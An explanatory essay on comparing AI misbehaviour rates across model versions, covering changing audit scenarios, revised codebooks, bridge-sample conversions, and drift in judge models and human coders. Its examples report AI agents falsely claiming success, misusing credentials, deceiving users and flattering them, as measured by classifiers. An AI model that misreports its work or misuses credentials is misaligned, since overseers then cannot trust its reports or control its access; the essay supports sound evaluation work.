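Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 warns that absolute scores are often hard to interpret and are mainly useful for comparing models. This is because the judge scores nearly every transcript on every metric, even those that have little to do with the scenario. A conversation about personal finances, for example, also gets a score for political propaganda.

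Suppose that 30% of an audit's scenarios give a model an incentive to deceive its user, and that it does so in a fifth of those and in none of the others. Its overall rate of deception is 6%. If the next version of the audit adds so many other scenarios that only 15% contain the incentive, the overall rate falls to 3%, even though the model behaves as before.

The audit grew from about 770 scenarios in February to about 2,100 in September, so the "user deception" scores in the two cards aren't comparable, even though both cards define the category the same way.

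Some definitions changed too. In February, sycophancy meant unprompted "excessive praise or validation of bad ideas", and in September it meant "excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". A model that apologizes too much could score worse in September without having changed. "Sabotage intent" disappeared from the list, but a metric called "evidence of misaligned goals" has almost the same definition, with "undermine" in place of "sabotage". Anthropic seems to have renamed the metric, and a reader who searched only for the old name would wrongly think it had been dropped.

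Comparing Opus 4.6's February score with Mythos 5.1's September score is therefore unsound. Comparisons within the September card are much better because they use the same scenarios and judge for all models compared. There, Mythos 5.1 had slightly more misaligned behavior than Claude Opus 5 and less than Claude Mythos 5.

The September card also includes a useful way to keep a trend comparable across models. Anthropic used automatic classifiers to look for misconduct during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards. Each model trained on a different mix of tasks, so Anthropic also reported results for the tasks the models had in common.

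The choice of tasks affected the results of a classifier that flags cases where a model's final report contradicts what it did. The classifier flagged about 0.45% of Opus 4.6's episodes over its full training mix and 0.59% on the shared tasks. Mythos 5.1's rate on the shared tasks was 0.18%, so the fair comparison shows a larger improvement than the full mix would suggest.

The difference was even greater for misuse of passwords and other credentials. On a fixed set of older tasks, every model's rate was below 0.01%, and the classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1. On its full mix of tasks, which included newer ones, Mythos 5.1's rate was 0.43%. Someone who compared this with the older models' rates on the fixed set would wrongly report that credential misuse had become much more common.

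However, results from the fixed set of tasks alone would make the problem look almost nonexistent. Old tasks may give new models few opportunities to misbehave in the ways they do now. A team should report results on the fixed set to show the trend, and on the full mix of tasks to show what the current model does.

### Converting an old rate with a bridge sample

A team can't always rerun old models, because the company may have retired or updated them and long agent runs are expensive. If the team kept its transcripts, it can recode some of them instead. Transcripts coded under both the old and new schemes form a bridge sample, which the team can use to link the two sets of results.

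Suppose an earlier codebook counted predictions such as "this should fix the bug" as false reports of success, but not statements that were literally true but misleading. The new codebook counts the misleading statements and excludes the predictions. If the old model had a rate of 30% under the old definition and a new model has a rate of 22% under the new one, the apparent improvement is 8 percentage points.

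The team draws a bridge sample from the old model's transcripts. It finds that 80% of the transcripts with the old code also get the new one, and that 5% of the transcripts without the old code now get it. For every 1,000 transcripts, this means:

| | New code | No new code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| No old code | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 275 | 725 | 1,000 |

The old model's rate under the new scheme is therefore 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 27.5%. The new model has improved by 27.5 − 22 = 5.5 points. The other 2.5 points of the 8-point drop came from the new definition.

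The sample has to include transcripts both with and without the old code. A team that recoded only those with the old code would miss the 35 new cases and estimate 24%, which would make the improvement look like only 2 points.

The same two percentages can convert other rates from the old scheme:

new rate = 0.05 + 0.75 × old rate

An old rate of 10% becomes 12.5%, a rate of 20% stays the same, and a rate of 40% becomes 35%. Multiplying every old rate by 27.5/30 would be wrong, because it would lower all of them.

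It is better to convert the old model's rate to the new scheme than to convert the new model's rate to the old scheme. Solving the formula for the new model gives an old-scheme rate of about 22.7%, an improvement of 7.3 points. This is a legitimate estimate of improvement under the old definition, but it assumes that the percentages from the old model's transcripts also apply to the new model. The estimate of 5.5 points doesn't need that assumption, because coders labeled the new model directly under the new scheme.

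The coders should apply both definitions afresh, without seeing the original labels. People don't repeat their own decisions perfectly, so some labels would change even if the wording stayed the same. If the team compared new labels with ones from a year ago, it would count this inconsistency as an effect of the new definition.

Sample size also matters. With 200 randomly chosen transcripts, the converted rate of 27.5% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, even if the old rate of 30% is exact. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 800 transcripts. Converting a rate through two similar revisions, with 200 transcripts each time, would give a margin of about 5 points.

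Rare codes are harder to convert. If the old rate were 2%, the converted rate would be 6.5%, and three quarters of the transcripts with the new code would be ones that didn't have the old code. The result would depend mostly on the estimate that 5% of transcripts without the old code get the new one, so most of the bridge sample should come from those transcripts.

### When the conversion doesn't carry over to another model

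The 80% and 5% describe how the new definition changes the coding of one model's transcripts. Another model can have the same rate under the old definition for different reasons.

Suppose a second old model also made false reports in 30% of runs under the old definition, but the new definition excludes half of these because they were predictions. If 5% of its other transcripts gained the code, its rate under the new scheme would be 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 18.5%. Applying the first model's conversion would give 27.5% instead.

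| | Second old model | New model | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new rates compared directly | 30% | 22% | 8 points better |
| With the first model's conversion | 27.5% | 22% | 5.5 points better |
| With its own bridge sample | 18.5% | 22% | 3.5 points worse |

The borrowed conversion gets the direction wrong. A larger bridge sample from the first model wouldn't help, because the error comes from a difference between the models.

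A conversion between old and new codes that works for one model is most likely to fail for another when the revision affects behavior that some models show much more than others, such as making cautious predictions. It can also fail when the tasks change, since a conversion based on short bug fixes may not suit runs that last for hours. The safest approach is to draw a bridge sample from every old model that will stay in the table. If this is too much work, the team can take a few dozen transcripts per model that were given the old code, recode them, and check whether roughly the same share keeps that code in each model. This will catch a gap as large as 80% against 50%, but not a small one.

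If one card compares models A and B, and the next compares B and C under new categories, adding the two differences can also give the wrong difference between A and C, even when both cards are correct. This is because the new categories may affect A's and B's results differently.

### Keeping versions of the codebook

Most of these repairs depend on records that are easy to keep. Each label and each published rate should include the version number of the codebook used. The team should keep the transcripts and every coder's labels for each code. It can recalculate rates from the stored labels when codes are merged, but it needs the transcripts to relabel cases when a code is split or its boundary moves.

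Every new version also needs a change log that identifies each change as a renaming, a merger, a split or a moved boundary. OpenAI did this well in its note about "gore", where it explained that the evaluation stayed the same. A code whose boundary has moved should get a new name or a visible version number. Otherwise, readers will connect the old and new rates even if the log describes the change.

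When a chart covers a period in which the categories were revised, the line should break at the revision, and at least one model should appear on both sides of the gap, with its rate under the old scheme on one side and under the new scheme on the other. Teams can reduce the number of gaps by collecting changes and making them together on a planned date.

Changing only one thing at a time also helps. A team that rewrites its definitions should apply them to the existing transcripts with the existing coders before adding new tasks or a new judge model. MAST's percentages are hard to interpret largely because the material and the labeling changed together.

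Some trends aren't worth saving because the old code measured the wrong thing. If "repeats steps" mostly counted sensible reruns, for example, even a careful conversion would only preserve numbers that never measured wasted effort. The team should then explain what was wrong with the old code, recode as many old transcripts as it can, and start a new series.

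## When the judge or the coders change between model versions

A published failure rate can change even if the codebook and the system stay the same. The team may have switched to a newer judge model or edited the judge's prompt. It may have hired new coders, or its existing coders may have become stricter or more lenient without noticing.

Improving the judge can make a system appear to get worse. Suppose two versions of a system both make false reports of success in 10% of runs. The old judge, used on the first version, catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs, so the measured rate is 7.8%. The new judge, used on the second version, catches 90% and still wrongly flags 2% of the other runs, so the measured rate is 10.8%. A chart of the two measured rates would show an increase of 3 percentage points, all of it due to the change of judge.

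### What happened when three judge models were updated

It is natural to assume that newer judges are stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this with 348 research proposals based on papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. They kept the proposals and the scoring instructions fixed, and had the old and new versions of three open-weight models score them. They distinguish three ways in which a new judge can fail to match the old one:

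| Failure | What the new judge does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted origin | Scores everything higher or lower by about the same amount | Estimate the shift on a small set and correct for it |
| Changed order | Weighs the criteria differently, so some proposals overtake others | Rescore the old material, or keep the old judge |
| Lost resolution | Gives nearly everything the same score | Don't use the new judge |

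A correction can't repair a changed order, because two proposals with the same old score may get different new ones.

Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, which Zhang and Yang describe as mainly a shifted origin. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the average stayed close but the order changed. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. This may have been an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores followed human reviewers' ratings more closely than any other judge's did.

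Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same final score, so its scores no longer distinguished most proposals from one another. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones.

If a team had used Mistral's scores to select the best 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection would have changed with the update, but that figure exaggerates the update's effect. All but about 20 of the 300 proposals in this comparison had the same score, so tie-breaking must have filled at least 70 of the 90 places. Scoring the same proposals twice with the old version also changed 38% of the selection. After allowing for this kind of noise, Zhang and Yang attributed about 14 percentage points of change to the new version.

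They propose a test of about 200 judge calls before any switch. Both versions repeatedly score a fixed set of items, called anchors. Theirs had 48 proposals, of which 12 were sound, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary. The team then checks three things in order:

1. If more than half of the new scores are identical, or the new judge barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones, the team rejects it.
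2. If the two versions agree on the ranking less than each version agrees with itself on a second run, the team rescores the old material or keeps the old judge.
3. If more than 10% of the anchors cross the pass mark, the team corrects for the shift.

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried the first and third checks on two new pairs of judges. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark, so a correction was needed under the test. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and 33% of the proposals crossed the pass mark. The correction reduced that share to 19%. Checking the anchors therefore revealed the problem but underestimated its size. In the second pair, DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one.

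By the second check, Qwen's order had changed too, because the two versions' rank correlation with each other (0.61) was lower than each version's correlation with itself (0.70 and 0.68). The same was true of every other pair with published figures. A team that applies all three checks should expect to rescore its old material after most updates.

### Essay graders shifted in both directions

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, also found no consistent direction. The study was preregistered, meaning that its hypotheses and analysis were fixed before the data collection. Twelve judge models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five pairs of models allowed a comparison between versions:

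| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next, so a team can't predict the next shift from the last one. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' average drop by 133 points even if they wrote exactly as before. Adjusting each version to 100 essays with human scores removed this false decline on average, though a typical attempt was still off by up to about 13 points.

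Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosting service, so the service's software could have caused some of the shift. A team that uses such a service would see the same effect on its trend whether the models or the software caused it.

Measuring correlation with human scores, a common way to check judges, would not have revealed these shifts. All twelve judges had similar correlations, from 0.47 to 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points. A constant shift in a judge's scores doesn't change the correlation, so a team also needs to compare the averages.

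### Editing the prompt can matter as much

*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 ICLR paper by Yuchen Zhu, reports an extreme case. ChatGPT judged the same eight saved Gemini outputs under three versions of a judge prompt. It marked all eight as lacking a required three-section structure under the first version and none under the other two. The average scores under the three versions were 0, 8 and 10 out of 10, respectively.

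Eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens, but they were identical each time, so the improvement can't have come from Gemini. Zhu recommends keeping the judge's version fixed and never pooling results from different judge prompts. Similarly, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test.

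Such a test should include a rerun of the old judge prompt. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), where a judge compared pairs of answers, changing the judging criteria moved the overall score by only half a point but changed the outcome for 26.9% of the prompts. Rerunning the judge with no changes would have altered about 20% of the outcomes anyway, so only the remaining 6.7 percentage points are evidence that the new criteria mattered.

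### The same failures in yes-or-no codes

These studies mostly concern scores or preferences between two answers, and none of them tested a failure taxonomy on agent transcripts. Still, each of Zhang and Yang's three failures has a counterpart in yes-or-no codes. Suppose an old and a new judge both label the same 200 transcripts for "false report of success":

| | Both yes | Only old | Only new | Neither | Old rate | New rate |
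|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted origin | 40 | 0 | 20 | 140 | 20% | 30% |
| Changed order | 20 | 20 | 20 | 140 | 20% | 20% |
| Lost resolution | 40 | 0 | 152 | 8 | 20% | 96% |

If the origin shifts, the new judge marks every transcript the old one did and 20 more, as if its threshold were lower. If the order changes, the rate stays at 20% but half of the marks move to different transcripts, so comparing only the rates would not reveal the change. If resolution is lost, the new judge marks almost everything, so its label gives very little information about any transcript.

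The remedies need some adapting for yes-or-no labels, because a team can't add a constant to them. After a shift in origin, the team can measure the new judge's recall and specificity and use them to correct the overall rate, but it won't know which individual labels are wrong. If the judge also gives a confidence for each label, the team can move the cutoff.

Zhang and Yang's first check also fails for rare codes. If a failure occurs in 5% of transcripts, even a perfect judge gives 95% of them the same label. The team should instead check whether the judge marks the code much more often in anchors where people found the failure than in anchors where they didn't.

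Some evidence suggests that when the judge changes, the share of cases labelled yes can stay stable even though the labels on individual cases change. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), four judge models assessed whether the agent's action had still had the required effect in 4,500 failed checks. Their rates of yes labels ranged from 4.9% to 5.7%. The paper concludes that the choice of judge barely matters, which holds for the rate but not for the individual labels. The least similar pair of judges agreed on 94.5% of cases, but because yes labels were so rare, this implies that only about half of one judge's yes labels matched the other's.

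Changing the judge can also shift the measured failure rate. Wang and colleagues examined the cases that judges of smartphone agents persistently got wrong. In these cases, judges built on GPT models mostly rejected successful runs (30 of 48 errors), while those built on Qwen models mostly accepted failed ones (71 of 78). Replacing a GPT-based judge with a Qwen-based one would probably make the same agents look more successful.

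Labels for where a failure happened may be even less stable. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), the two most similar judge models picked the same faulty step in only 21 of 57 transcripts.

### When human coders drift

Human coders' standards can also change, and this is hard to distinguish from a change in the material. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* separated the two in clinical exams by inserting recorded performances among the live ones. Examiners scored the recordings 6.2% lower late in the sequence than early in it. Because the recordings were the same, the examiners must have become stricter.

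Coders don't always drift. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* found almost no drift over nine months, though it cites an earlier study that found some after only a week. Coders can also drift after training. In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, every observer passed a test before coding began, but one still drifted. Other observers discovered this when they later coded ten random videos without seeing the first results.

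A team can check whether its coders have changed how they mark transcripts by mixing old transcripts into a new batch, with dates and model names removed. Suppose the coders marked false reports in 20% of the old model's transcripts last year and in 30% of the new model's this year. The team adds 100 random old transcripts to this year's batch. The coders marked 20 of these last year and now mark 28. The fair comparison is therefore 30% against about 28%, and most of the apparent rise came from the change in the coders' marking.

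The estimate of the coders' shift is rough. If ten of the old transcripts gained the code and two lost it, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 15 percentage points. The old transcripts also have to be a random sample. If the team chose only transcripts that had the code, some would have been given it by mistake, and the rate would fall on a second reading even if nobody's standards had changed.

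New coders are a separate risk, so they should code some old transcripts before they start on new ones. The team should still divide each model's transcripts among all its coders. *The layer of lesson preparation delegated to AI predicts classroom discourse quality*, which followed mathematics teachers over a school year, spread its six coders evenly across four rounds of recordings, so one strict coder could affect every round but was unlikely to create a trend.

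### Recoding a fixed set at every change

For a judge model, the routine is similar:

1. Keep the full transcripts of every model in the trend.
2. Store the judge's exact version, prompt and settings with each label, and use a dated model version where the provider offers one.
3. Set aside anchor transcripts that people have labeled, and never use them to write or improve the prompt.
4. Before any change, have the old and new judges each label the anchors twice.
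5. If the labels differ more between judges than between reruns, recode the old transcripts with the new judge before extending the trend.

Recording the judge's version matters because a provider can replace the model behind a service without notice. For this reason, *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring tool for search and recommendation systems, logs the judge's identity and alert rate on every run. A sudden jump in alerts can prompt someone to rerun the anchors.

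*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) points out that a fixed version is available only until the company retires the model. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study. It is therefore worth running a new judge on the anchors while the old one is still available, or using an open-weight model that the team can store itself.

A judge's error rates can change between model versions even if the judge stays the same. Singh et al. (2026) found in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that models trained as judges did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training. A judge could similarly miss a new model's failures because they look unfamiliar, so people should still label a sample of each new model's transcripts.

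The anchors have to resemble the material the judge will label. The version of Mistral that gave 93% of research proposals the same score still distinguished good code from faulty code, so a test on code would not have revealed the problem.

A team needs more anchors to detect a smaller shift. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and the smallest shift took about 100. Yes-or-no codes need more anchors, because each label carries less information than a score out of 1,000. Suppose a new judge adds a code to 10% of transcripts and removes it from none. On 20 anchors, about two labels would change, which could easily be chance. At least six labels would have to change in the same direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and 100 anchors would give a 94% chance of seeing that many.

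### Did the system change, or the judge?

Some teams monitor a product continuously and need to know whether falling scores come from a worse product or a changed judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates these causes with two alarms. The main alarm goes off if the judge's scores for the product's new outputs fall. The anchor alarm uses 200 old outputs with human scores, called anchors. After every five new outputs, the current judge rescores one random anchor, and the program tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human one. A worse product can't affect this gap, because the anchors and their human scores never change.

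The anchor alarm works like a set of bets that the gap has changed. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, which grows when the gap moves in the predicted direction and shrinks when it doesn't. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that any given stake ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. Five scoring criteria and two directions make ten bets, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the team checks. By contrast, in Li's simulations, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers where nothing had changed.

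| What happens | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm goes off | No change detected |
| The anchor alarm goes off, either alone or no later than a set number of outputs after the main alarm | The judge changed |
| The main alarm goes off, and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within that window | The system changed |

The window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, which can set off the main alarm first.

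Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The method detected the change in 60 of 60 streams of chatbot answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy test because the new judge was more lenient and the main alarm responds only to falling scores.

A stricter judge prompt was a harder test. With a window of 50 outputs, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 streams of chatbot answers. With a window of 300, it did so in 10 of those streams and in none of the 120 streams of summaries. The number of anchors mattered even more. In another test, which used an artificially harsh judge, the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams when it had 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 outputs.

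The method assumes that the human scores remain a good standard. If the team changes its mind about what counts as a good answer and updates the judge to match, the anchor alarm may go off because the judge correctly disagrees with the outdated human scores. Li also pools all topics, so a judge that changed only on programming questions might go undetected. When both alarms go off within the window, the method reports a changed judge even if the product also got worse.

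The anchor alarm also can't detect an unchanged judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on another.

A team that compares model releases a few times a year can use a simpler method, which is to have both judges label both models' transcripts. Suppose these are the rates of false reports:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 27% |
| New model | 22% | 30% |

A chart that switched judges along with the model would show a rise from 20% to 30%. Changing only the model (within either column) adds 2 or 3 points, while changing only the judge (within either row) adds 7 or 8, so most of the apparent rise comes from the judge.

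If one judge showed an improvement and the other a decline, people would have to label transcripts from both models to find out which judge was right. If the old judge is no longer available, the team can still compare the models under one standard by scoring both with the new judge, provided that it kept the old model's transcripts.
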